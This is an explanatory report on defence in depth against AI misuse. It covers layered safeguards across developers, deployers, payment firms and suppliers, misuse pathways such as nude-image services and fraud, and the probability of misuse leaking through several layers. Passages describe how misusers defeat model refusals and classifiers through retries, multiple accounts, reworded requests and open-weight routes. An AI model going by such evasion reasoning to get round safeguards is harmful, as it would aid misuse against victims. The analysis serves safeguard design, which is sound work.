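# Defence in depth against AI misuse: dividing safeguards among developers, deployers and outside gatekeepers

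## What defence in depth means and who the actors are

Defence in depth is the practice of guarding against a harm with several independent safeguards, so that the harm occurs only if all of them fail. Armies had the idea first, and nuclear engineers made it a formal doctrine. AI developers have adopted it because no safeguard they have built so far is reliable by itself. It has a further advantage against misuse, because a person who wants to do harm with an AI system usually also needs things from other firms, which may be able to refuse to supply them. For example, a fraudster needs a way to reach victims and an account to receive their money, and a poisoner needs chemicals.

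Misuse here means a person's deliberate use of an AI system to harm others. It excludes carelessness and malfunctions, which nobody intends. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, grew out of a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub ran in April 2024. It also separates misuse from "reckless use", because the remedies differ. Safer product design helps careless users but does much less to stop someone who removes the safety features on purpose. For deliberate misuse, the paper looks to public safety measures and preparedness.

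The developer is the organisation that trains a model, and the deployer is the organisation that runs it as a service or product. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a company that puts another firm's model in its own tutoring app is only a deployer. An outside gatekeeper neither trains nor runs the model but controls something a misuser needs, such as payment, web hosting, an audience or a material. A layer is one safeguard, or one actor's set of safeguards, that can stop a misuse when others have failed. The misuse pathway is the series of steps that lead from a person's intention to the harm.

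How much a deployer can do depends on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments with guidance from over 100 experts, lists seven degrees of release. Nobody outside the company can access the most restricted models. Others are available through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers send requests to a model on the company's own servers. All of these count as closed. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

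Nobody can recall open weights after release, and users can remove a model's safety training and run it where no one is watching. A misuser can therefore deploy the model himself, which removes every safeguard that relied on a separate deployer. Whether a release matters depends on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, this test can miss a large increase in risk that builds up over a series of releases, each adding only a little.

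### From trenches to reactors

Wellock (2016), the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the phrase "defence in depth" to the First World War, when the French and German armies dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points to prevent a breakthrough at the front line. He finds its nuclear roots among the people responsible for the safety of the Manhattan Project's plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. By 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission was applying the same logic to protecting the public. It wrote, in a report that NRC (2016) quotes, that even the destruction of a reactor core would endanger nobody outside unless two further lines of defence also failed.

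Later nuclear guidance builds mostly on *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Designers had begun with physical barriers between radioactive material and the outside world. Nothing protected the barriers themselves, so engineers surrounded them with levels of equipment and procedure. At first there were three levels: cautious design, control systems to catch abnormal operation, and safety systems for the accidents that designers had foreseen. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, the scheme settled at five levels, with the addition of management of accidents worse than the design allowed for and emergency response outside the plant.

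Some of INSAG's rules for nuclear plants apply to AI almost unchanged. Prevention takes priority over limiting damage, because a plant usually behaves less predictably once it has left its normal state. The levels must be independent of each other. Having several levels does not justify running the plant with one missing. This last rule is easy to forget in AI, where a company can always point to safeguards that someone else should have.

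INSAG also warned that a fire, a flood or an earthquake could disable several levels at once. In 2011 that happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), a booklet for regulators from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), describes the sequence. The earthquake cut all six power lines into the site. The tsunami then knocked out all but one of the emergency alternating-current supplies and nearly all the electrical systems, and it cut the plant off from the water that carried its heat away. Eventually the instruments failed too. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or weakness makes several layers fail together. The NEA concluded that defence in depth was still valid but that its application to external hazards needed work. The value of a stack of AI safeguards also depends heavily on how many weaknesses the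 safeguards share.

Chemical engineers include the same requirement in their term "independent protection layers". An alarm and a shut-off valve that both depend on one faulty sensor do not count as two layers. Other fields are less strict, and even in the nuclear industry, Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people had not always used or defined "defence in depth" consistently. An outsider therefore learns little from a company's claim to practise defence in depth until the company says which layers it has and what each depends on.

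Most people outside engineering know defence in depth through the Swiss cheese model. The psychologist James Reason pictured each barrier as a slice of cheese, with holes for its weaknesses. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with a patient coming to harm when they all happen to line up. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* distinguishes holes that are active failures, meaning errors and violations by front-line staff, from latent ones, such as a flawed design or a poor management decision. The picture became so popular that in 2000 the safety expert Ronald Westrum told a US advisory committee about a conference where six speakers in a row had shown it.

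Reason's model fits misuse less well than medicine because it assumes that the holes in the safeguards line up by chance, whereas misusers look for them. They try again after a refusal, and may leave those safeguards behind by moving to another tool, firm or country (displacement). Failure rates measured on ordinary users will therefore understate how often a determined person gets through. However, misusers also leave traces. Someone turned away by one firm has often given it a name, card number or internet address, which the next firm could use if anyone passed it on.

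### The four layers of the International AI Safety Report

The best-known version for AI is also a cheese diagram. It appears in an update to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and has four slices in a fixed order. The first is training, in which developers steer a model away from harmful behaviour, for example by having people rate its answers and training it on the ratings. The second is deployment, where classifiers (separate models that label inputs or outputs as permitted or forbidden) and other guardrails make harmful content harder to obtain. The third is monitoring after release, with tools such as watermarks and records of a file's origin that help investigators detect misuse. The fourth is societal resilience, which is society's capacity to resist, recover from or adapt to harm that the technical measures let through.

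The case for layering starts from how often technical safeguards fail. By developers' own figures, attackers given ten tries got round the safeguards on models released up to mid-2025 about half the time, even after some improvement. The 2026 edition compares layering with public health, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together cut infections substantially. The analogy explains the idea well, but it is no reason to think that AI safeguards fail as independently of each other as masks and vaccines do. Bengio and colleagues also find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work in an AI context.

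The 2026 edition says that defence in depth for AI will include controls outside the model, such as control over the materials for a biological attack. These materials include reagents, the substances a laboratory needs to carry out reactions. If a model gives out dangerous information, it does less damage when the person who asked cannot buy the ingredients. The edition also lists screening of synthetic DNA orders, checks on customers' identities, and login systems that require more than a password.

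The diagram is organised by the stages of a model's life, however, and shows little about who has to act. Developers are responsible for training and deployers for deployment, but the societal resilience slice covers nearly everyone else. It groups a DNA company that turns down an order with a school that teaches children about fake videos, although only the company can block a specific person's attempt. That difference matters a lot to anyone who must assign duties. The diagram fits open-weight models even less well, because the deployment slice may be missing, in which case outside gatekeepers have to do more.

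### What each actor can see and refuse

Srikumar and colleagues come closer to a division by actor. They take one harm, non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent), and describe what each firm could do about it. The developer can screen the training data. A company that adapts the model can add content filters, and a hosting site can enforce rules against models tailored to producing such images. Application developers can build in detection and a way for users to report abuse, while social platforms can limit the spread of the images. They also warn that these firms differ in incentives, awareness and control, and that some responsibilities can end up with none of them.

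Their chain runs from computing and data providers to platforms and users. It omits payment firms, network defenders and suppliers of materials, although each can block a step that some misusers cannot avoid. The table adds them.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can refuse | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data; results of tests before release | To train on dangerous material; to release a model or its weights | Who will run an open-weight copy, and for what |
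| Model host (a site that offers models for download) | Uploaded models, their descriptions, the uploader's account | To list a model, or to keep it listed | What a downloader does on his own machine; where else copies exist |
| Deployer | Requests, answers, account details, patterns of use over time | A request, a customer or continued access | Whether the stated purpose is true; what the user does with an answer or asks of other tools |
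| App store or social platform | Apps, posts, advertisements, user complaints | A listing, a post, an advertisement, an account | Often, which tool made the content; what happens once the conversation moves elsewhere |
| Payment firm | Payer, payee, amount, timing, disputes | A merchant, an account, a transfer | What story persuaded the payer; what the money will buy |
| Network defender (a security team or firm that protects computers) | Logins, traffic and files on the systems it protects | A login, a connection, a program | Who is behind an attack; often, whether AI helped; what happens on systems it does not protect |
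| Materials supplier | The order, the buyer's details, the delivery address, any stated use | The sale | What the buyer already owns or orders elsewhere; what he has asked a model |

No actor in the table sees the whole misuse pathway. In an investment fraud, for example, the deployer sees someone asking for a persuasive brochure, the social platform sees an advertisement for a financial product, and the victim's bank sees a customer paying a new recipient. Each step looks ordinary and legitimate, and the fraud becomes obvious only when someone puts the steps together. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar gap among cloud providers, developers and model hosts, which share so little information that it is hard to tell which risks are the most likely or the most serious.

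A large company can fill several rows at once. Google trains models, runs them, and owns both an app store and a video platform. Srikumar and colleagues note that with closed models, a single firm can take on roles that several firms would otherwise share, which may simplify accountability but also centralises control and leaves outsiders with less to inspect. But such a company sees more of the pathway only if its departments share information, and even then it does not sell the reagents or hold every victim's bank account.

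Seeing only part of what a person is doing is also a smaller problem for some actors than for others. A DNA supplier can turn down an order for a dangerous sequence without knowing what the customer asked a chatbot, because the order is alarming enough on its own. Requests for ordinary things, such as a common solvent, a brochure or a transfer to a new payee, are harder to judge, and a firm that refused them all would lose its honest customers. To identify the few linked to misuse, the firm needs information beyond the single transaction, perhaps a pattern across orders, a check on the buyer, or a warning that another firm is legally allowed or required to give.

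## Tracing a misuse step by step to find where it can be stopped

Before choosing any defence, computer security specialists write down who might attack, with what resources and by what route. This exercise, called threat modelling, also works for misuse of AI. It is a better place to start than a list of available safeguards, which doesn't show which of them a particular misuser would encounter.

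### The procedure

Tracing a misuse starts with listing its steps and identifying who would take them, because a teenager and a state-backed hacking group may follow the same route with very different amounts of money and patience. The misuse also has to be specific. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that researchers who write about "cybersecurity risk" often lump together threats that need separate analysis, such as finding flaws in software and writing malware.

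The list should extend well beyond the AI system. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the route to harm into five stages: a developer creates a capability, it becomes available to users, someone uses it harmfully, a first harm follows, and wider consequences follow from that. In the paper's example of spear phishing, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive messages tailored to individual people, gets into an arms manufacturer's systems, and sells what he finds to a foreign state that copies the weapon. Without any change to the model, the manufacturer can make its staff's contact details harder to find, warn staff about suspicious messages, and limit how many people can open sensitive files. It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that a successful thief gets less of value.

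For each step, the designer then asks five questions:

1. Who controls the step?
2. What can that actor observe? A firm cannot act on a purpose that it has no way of seeing.
3. Can it refuse? It may lack the legal right, the technical means or the time.
4. How easily can the misuser substitute another tool, supplier or method?
5. How many honest users would a refusal hurt?

The best steps to defend are those where somebody can refuse and the misuser has few substitutes, provided that the refusals do not fall mainly on honest people. The question about substitutes is the easiest to get wrong, because a firm can count the misusers it turns away but rarely learns where they went next. Few misuses have a step that does well on all five questions, so the result is usually a short list of steps worth defending.

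### A paid service that makes nude images of real people

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented. They count 11 kinds in five roles: creating the images, distributing them, helping people discover the tools and the images, supplying infrastructure, and taking payment. A paid service that turns ordinary photographs into nude images involves two sorts of misuser, the operator who runs it and the customers who use it. Their steps are roughly these:

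1. The operator obtains an image model. The actors are the people who compile training data, the model's developer, and any site that hosts the model for download.
2. The operator puts a website or app online. The actors are cloud and web-hosting companies, domain-name services, and companies that supply a sign-in system.
3. Customers find the service. The actors are search engines, advertising platforms, app stores, and the online communities where people swap advice.
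4. A customer uploads a photograph of the victim. The only actor is the operator.
5. The customer pays. The actors are card companies, other payment firms, and cryptocurrency services.
6. The customer shares the image or threatens to. The actors are social platforms, messaging services, and websites that specialise in such images.

The operator is hard to stop when he chooses a model if he can use one with open weights. Many image models run on a phone or a laptop, and Kapoor and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to stop them spreading, although a hosting site can still remove versions that someone has tailored to this purpose. The developer of a closed model can refuse his requests, but it has to block every route to the model. In January 2026, after people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make thousands of sexualised images, the social platform X limited use of Grok on X to paying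 subscribers. Ding and colleagues report that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's own website and app.

Only the operator controls the upload, and he doesn't want to refuse it. Hosting companies, app stores, advertising platforms and payment firms are much better placed to step in, because they deal with his business as a whole and he has to make its purpose fairly plain to attract customers. A payment firm can therefore drop the operator without judging any single image, and with almost no harm to honest users.

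Some operators can replace a lost supplier more easily than others. A large site for sexual deepfakes closed in May 2025 after a critical service provider withdrew. But when the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people, users moved more than 5,000 of those models to another host. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already singled out Civitai in *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones*, because it had let users post bounties for sexual images of real people. They thought such choke points were a more promising target than the open models themselves.

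Taking down a shared image happens after the victim has already suffered some of the harm, but it works whatever tool made the image. US lawmakers have mostly targeted the individuals involved. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly target technology companies, and the one federal law covers only the platforms where people post the images. The law has therefore largely left the steps where an operator depends most on other firms to those firms' own policies.

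### How the best step differs between misuses

The same questions give different answers for other misuses.

| Misuse | Steps in outline | Promising place to refuse | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid nude-image service | Obtain a model, open a site, attract customers, take payment, deliver images | Web hosts, app stores and payment firms | The operator may find another supplier |
| Impersonation fraud | Pose as a relative, official or employer; reach the victim; persuade; collect the money | The victim's bank and the bank that holds the receiving account | The victim wants to pay, and most similar payments are honest |
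| Network intrusion | Find a weakness, get in, reach valuable systems, steal or damage data | The target's own systems | The attacker can move on to a less protected target |
| Chemical or biological attack | Plan, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent, release it | Suppliers of materials | Many materials have ordinary uses, and nobody can undo a release |

Network intrusion differs from other misuses because the attacker may not need to buy anything. There may be no supplier who can refuse him, so stopping him is left to whoever runs the computers he wants to enter. Substitution is different too, because a hospital that improves its defences may only divert the attacker to another hospital. That is a reason to fix flaws in widely used software, which protects every organisation that installs the fix.

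### Marginal risk

Tracing a pathway does not show how much AI contributes to the harm, and a designer of safeguards needs to know this before asking a developer to restrict a model. This contribution is the marginal risk, and Kapoor and colleagues devised a six-step assessment of it for models with open weights. The assessor identifies the threat and the people behind it, establishes how much of the harm already occurs, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could counter the added risk, and states any uncertainties and assumptions.

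How much risk an open language model adds depends on what it is compared with. A model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. If the comparison is with a closed model, the added risk depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and the assessor should not assume that they do.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this scheme to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. None of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues did not conclude that the studies were wrong. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake nude images. People could already make these with Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But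 open models let people with no expertise make images of a specific person, and the harm was already visible. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too, with better access to the systems concerned.

That second rating dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Kapoor and Narayanan have since become less confident about this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI might upset the balance again. Anyone who relies on the earlier rating should redo the assessment with current models.

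Marginal risk is also easy to misapply. A high marginal risk is a reason to restrict a model, or to strengthen a defence that AI is starting to overwhelm. The pathway still needs defending when the marginal risk is low, because a bank that blocks a fraudulent transfer protects its customer equally well whether a person or a model wrote the fraudster's script. The assessment also can't settle whether to release a model because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out the benefits of release and any risks nobody has thought of yet.

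According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Even a careful comparison made on release day can go out of date once users alter the model.

### The dispute over models and downstream defences

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for the safety of a model considered apart from any particular application. "Downstream" safety is the safety of a system in the setting where people use it. Engineers assess the downstream safety of a self-driving car, for example, against the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet. Researchers disagree about which of the two deserves most of the effort against misuse.

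Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for downstream defences in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. Their first example is a phishing email, which may say only that a project deadline is close and that the recipient should open a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never receives. To refuse all phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Disinformation poses a similar problem, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself.

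They separate this from the complaint that people can trick models into breaking their rules. Developers might one day prevent such tricks, but a model that always followed its rules would still write the phishing email. They conclude that defences belong mainly where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and blocklists of malicious web addresses, which work equally well on messages that people write.

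The argument about missing context is convincing for requests that look ordinary, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some requests do not look ordinary. A developer should train its model to refuse to produce sexual images of children, because these are wrong whatever the user intends. They first put intimate images of adults in the same category, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. They now say that many developers reasonably refuse all nude images, since this burdens honest users far less than refusing to write any emails would. How much a refusal burdens honest users is the fifth question of the procedure, and a small burden can justify a crude refusal even when the model lacks context.

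They are less persuasive on biological weapons. They argue that most of an attacker's questions would be about biology in general, so a developer could be sure of giving no help only by refusing all bioengineering questions. But one layer does not have to block all help. A model that refuses the few requests that are alarming in themselves removes some of it and leaves the rest to other layers. The essay also treats information as the easy part of such an attack, a judgement about the models of early 2024.

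Missing context doesn't excuse AI companies from acting either, because a deployer can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and compare them with an attack that has since come to light. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is far easier than building safety into the model. They count it as a possible advantage of closed models, though they had little public evidence on how well it worked. Their argument still leaves deployers with plenty to do, and is strongest against relying on the model's own refusals.

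In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the wider system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. A stronger objection is that many downstream defences do not exist yet. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and call the US government's efforts so far underwhelming. Improving those defences takes legislation, money and cooperation among many bodies, while restricting AI companies requires far fewer people to agree.

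Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay responds to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers are too unpredictable to leave to the usual process and justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such restrictions rely on a single choke point. Controls on nuclear weapons could at least rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent material, and they say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If one technical advance made capable models cheap to train, a country that had relied on restriction would have little else to protect it.

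Even so, a few months can be valuable if defenders use them. Bernardi and colleagues, who take a position between the two camps, therefore recommend releasing powerful models in stages. Companies could use the most advanced systems to find and repair software flaws before weaker, widely available systems can exploit them. They want society to adapt as well as restrict models, and they expect the restrictions to become less effective as training gets cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

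They also acknowledge that adaptation can be too slow. Society took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking, and AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Delay matters most where even a brief failure could do permanent damage. Banks and platforms can learn from each fraud that gets through, with real but limited losses to the victims, but nobody can safely learn from a released pathogen. For harms of that kind, it makes sense to refuse requests early, including at the model, and to accept more mistaken refusals of honest users than anyone would tolerate for requests to write emails.

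### What 76 experts thought would work

Direct evidence on which safeguards reduce harm is scarce, so Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They compiled 27 measures from the literature and approached 303 people who worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The 76 who completed the survey rated on a five-point scale whether each measure would reduce four kinds of large-scale risk. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together, and could mark any measure as technically infeasible.

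Respondents were most likely to agree that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, with 70 to 91% agreeing, depending on the risk. The figures were 70 to 86% for pre-release risk assessments, 62 to 87% for pre-release outside audits, and 51 to 84% for filtering inputs and outputs. Respondents called customer checks infeasible more often than any other measure, but only 9% did so.

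These figures are opinions about ideal versions of the measures. Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well, and a competent regulator oversaw it. They gave no specific attack scenarios and did not ask respondents to weigh costs. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, where people would know most about what is practical. The response rate was 25%, and people already worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. The three most popular measures also don't stop anyone directly, because a report or an audit prevents misuse only if someone acts on it.

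The survey has a more basic limit as evidence in the dispute over where effort belongs. All 27 measures were ones that AI model providers could take, so respondents could not rank a filter against a bank's checks or a chemical supplier's refusal to sell.

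## Working out how much several safeguards stop together

Experts can rate safeguards one at a time, but a misuser usually has to get past several. How much the safeguards stop together depends on whether they fail on the same attempts, how often the misuser can try again, and whether he can bypass them. A worked example with illustrative percentages shows how much each of these matters. "Testing the whole arrangement" covers measuring actual leak rates.

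### Three layers that each leak 10%

Suppose that someone who wants to make a poison must get past a model's own refusals, then a classifier, and then a chemical supplier's check on its customers. Each layer has a leak rate of 10%, meaning that it lets through one misuse attempt in ten. If the layers fail independently, getting past one makes getting past the next neither easier nor harder, and the leak rates multiply:

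0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes a passage in which Jonathan Bendor uses the same numbers for a car with three separate brake circuits.

This multiplication is the main reason not to rely on a single layer. A lone safeguard would have to stop 999 attempts in 1,000 to do as well as these three mediocre ones, and AI developers have struggled to get near that. In 2025, attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time, which is roughly 7% per try if the tries were independent. If somebody finds a flaw in a lone safeguard, there is also no other layer to stop them. And no safeguard covers every misuse pathway, so even a perfect check on chemical orders would do nothing about fraud.

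But independence is a strong assumption. Engineers commonly correct for it with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain for engineering students. The model divides each component's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable every component at once. The Greek letter beta (β) stands for the share that disables them all. Fleming was concerned with how often equipment breaks down, but the same division works for the share of attempts that a layer lets through. For n layers that each leak a share q:

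joint leak ≈ βq + ((1 − β) × q)^n

If β is a tenth, each layer's 10% leak consists of 1% that it shares with the others and 9% of its own. The three layers together then leak 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.0107, or about 1.1%. That is more than ten times the 0.1% that independent layers would leak, even though each layer still leaks 10%.

| Number of layers | Joint leak, independent failures | Joint leak, a tenth of failures shared |
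|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Adding layers cannot bring the right-hand column below 1%, because the same 1% gets through every layer. Making the layers more independent by halving β would reduce the leak of three layers to about 0.6%, a much larger improvement than adding a fourth layer would give.

Engineers find out what layers share by looking for "coupling factors", common features that expose several components to the same cause of failure. Rausand and Lundteigen list the same design, software, staff, procedures and location, among others. Location was the problem in what Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, calls a classic case. A DC-10 airliner's three hydraulic systems all ran through one part of the fuselage, so an accident that destroyed that part disabled them all.

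The 10% for β is at the upper end of what engineers assume for well-understood equipment. A checklist in the standard IEC 61508 gives values of 1 to 10% for sensors, and an older one from 1987 goes up to 30%. With β at 30%, the three layers would leak 3%. These values rest largely on expert judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the standard's scores look somewhat arbitrary. The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer, when in practice it might defeat only two of the three. But there is little reason to expect two safeguards from the same AI company to share fewer weaknesses than two pressure sensors do.

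### Retries and easier routes

If the layers together let through 0.1% of attempts, a misuser who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). A simple script can send that many requests. If the layers share a tenth of their failures, he needs only 93 attempts for the same chance.

Now suppose that each blocked try also carries a 20% chance that the misuser loses his access for good. Call his chance of eventually succeeding S. His next try succeeds with probability 0.001. If it fails, he keeps his access with probability 0.8 and is back where he started:

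S = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.8 × S

Solving this gives S = 0.001 ÷ 0.2008, or about 0.5%. On average he gets five tries before he either succeeds or loses access. Even if each blocked try carried only a 1% chance of losing access, his chance of ever succeeding would be 9%, however persistent he was. A modest limit on retries therefore reduces his chance of success more than most improvements to the layers themselves.

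The limit works only as well as the deployer can recognise him when he comes back. With a hundred accounts, his chance rises from 0.5% to 39%. A strict limit also shuts out honest people whose requests a filter has blocked by mistake, a problem discussed in "What deployers can do: filters, monitoring and customer checks". Real tries are also not independent. A misuser gains little by repeating an identical request, but one who learns from each refusal will do better than the calculation suggests, and once he finds a request that works he can reuse it.

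A misuser may also find a route that avoids some of the layers. If he runs an open-weight model himself, only the supplier's check remains. The leak on that route is 10%, so ten independent tries would give him a 65% chance of at least one success. A fourth layer on the original route would make no difference to him. Even if only one misuser in ten took the easier route, the leak across all of them would be 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%, the same as the leak from shared failures. Anyone who can fund only one improvement should look at the easiest remaining route before adding a layer to a harder one.

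### What counts as a separate layer

Chemical engineers have rules about which safeguards may be included in this multiplication. They use a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which takes one accident scenario at a time. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, the analyst estimates how often something starts the accident and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer fails. The result is an expected number of accidents a year, which the company compares with the risk it has decided to tolerate. For misuse, the starting event is an attempt. If 0.1% of attempts get past all the safeguards, a thousand attempts a year lead to one success a year on average, which might be tolerable for petty fraud but not for the release of a pathogen.

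According to *LOPA*, an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), a safeguard counts as a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective safeguard prevents the harm whenever it works as designed. A warning label on a chatbot's answer would not be effective against misuse, because someone intent on misuse can ignore it.

A safeguard is independent if it doesn't depend on another layer's components or on the event that started the accident. The second condition is easy to overlook in misuse, where the starting event is someone acting on a plan. A form that asks customers to state their purpose depends entirely on what that person chooses to write. It becomes a safeguard only when someone checks the answer against evidence the customer doesn't control.

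A safeguard is auditable if somebody can confirm that it performs as claimed. The Petro Solutions' *Rules for Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* applies this to both the layer's ability to prevent the harm and its assumed probability of failure. An AI company does not meet this standard if it says its filter stops 90% of dangerous requests but lets nobody test the filter.

A deployer might run one classifier on users' requests and another on the model's answers, with both trained on similar examples of forbidden material. Either can stop an attempt by itself, but they are not independent. A kind of request that the examples omit may well get past both, and the same staff probably wrote the rules that both enforce. An analyst should count them as one layer unless tests show otherwise. To test this, the analyst can measure how many of the attempts that got past one classifier also get past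 the other. If each classifier lets through 10% of all attempts, but the answer classifier lets through 60% of those that the request classifier missed, the pair lets through 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. That is better than the 10% for one classifier, but much worse than the 1% obtained by multiplying the two published leak rates.

A classifier and a supplier's check make a much better pair, because the supplier's staff judge the order and the buyer, and a request worded to confuse the classifier won't confuse them. The two safeguards are still not fully independent, since a misuser who gets past the classifier may also use the model to write a convincing application to the supplier. The supplier can reduce this dependence by relying on records and references that the misuser could not have made up.

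The consultancy Primatech warns that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another, and that mistakes in judging this are common. For example, the supplier's check does nothing to stop someone who already owns the chemical, and it cannot count towards protection against fraud. A company that counts every safeguard against every misuse will therefore overstate its protection against most of them.

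### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Having different people build the safeguards seems like a way to make them independent. Software engineers tried something similar with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its wing slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if the programs' outputs differed too much.

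Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The specification was for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million.

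Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave a wrong result in just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Roughly half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, as the task required. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but on a computer with limited precision they give different answers in borderline cases. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The programmers had not copied from each other, and programmers at different universities made the same mistakes. They had found the same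 parts of the problem hard and misunderstood them in the same way. The most experienced real-time programmer also made several mistakes that others made.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers were students with less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson did not claim that their result would hold for every program, or that N-version programming never works. They thought enough versions might still reach a required reliability, if the calculation allowed for versions failing together. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

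The result matters for AI safeguards because their weaknesses are more like design faults in software than worn-out parts. A spare pump helps so much because pumps wear out at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this reasoning does not automatically apply to design faults. Two AI companies that hire similar people, read the same research and find the same requests hard to judge may build filters with similar gaps, even without communicating. Misusers also look for such gaps, whereas Knight and Leveson drew their tests at random.

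Language models have made the old question practical again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with many versions of a program now that models have made each one easy to write. If a single model writes all the versions, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did. Several classifiers may likewise share mistakes if a company uses one model to generate their training examples.

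Testing cannot always settle whether layers are independent, either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare, as in software that keeps an aircraft flying. If 0.1% of attempts get past all the layers, testers would need about 10,000 attempts to see ten succeed. A company could manage that for its own software, but hardly for a chain that included a supplier. Where nobody can run enough tests, a designer has to find likely shared weaknesses by examining how the layers work. Knight and Leveson recommended the same to software engineers. They observed that hardware designers look for ways components could fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make designs different.

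### When another safeguard makes things worse

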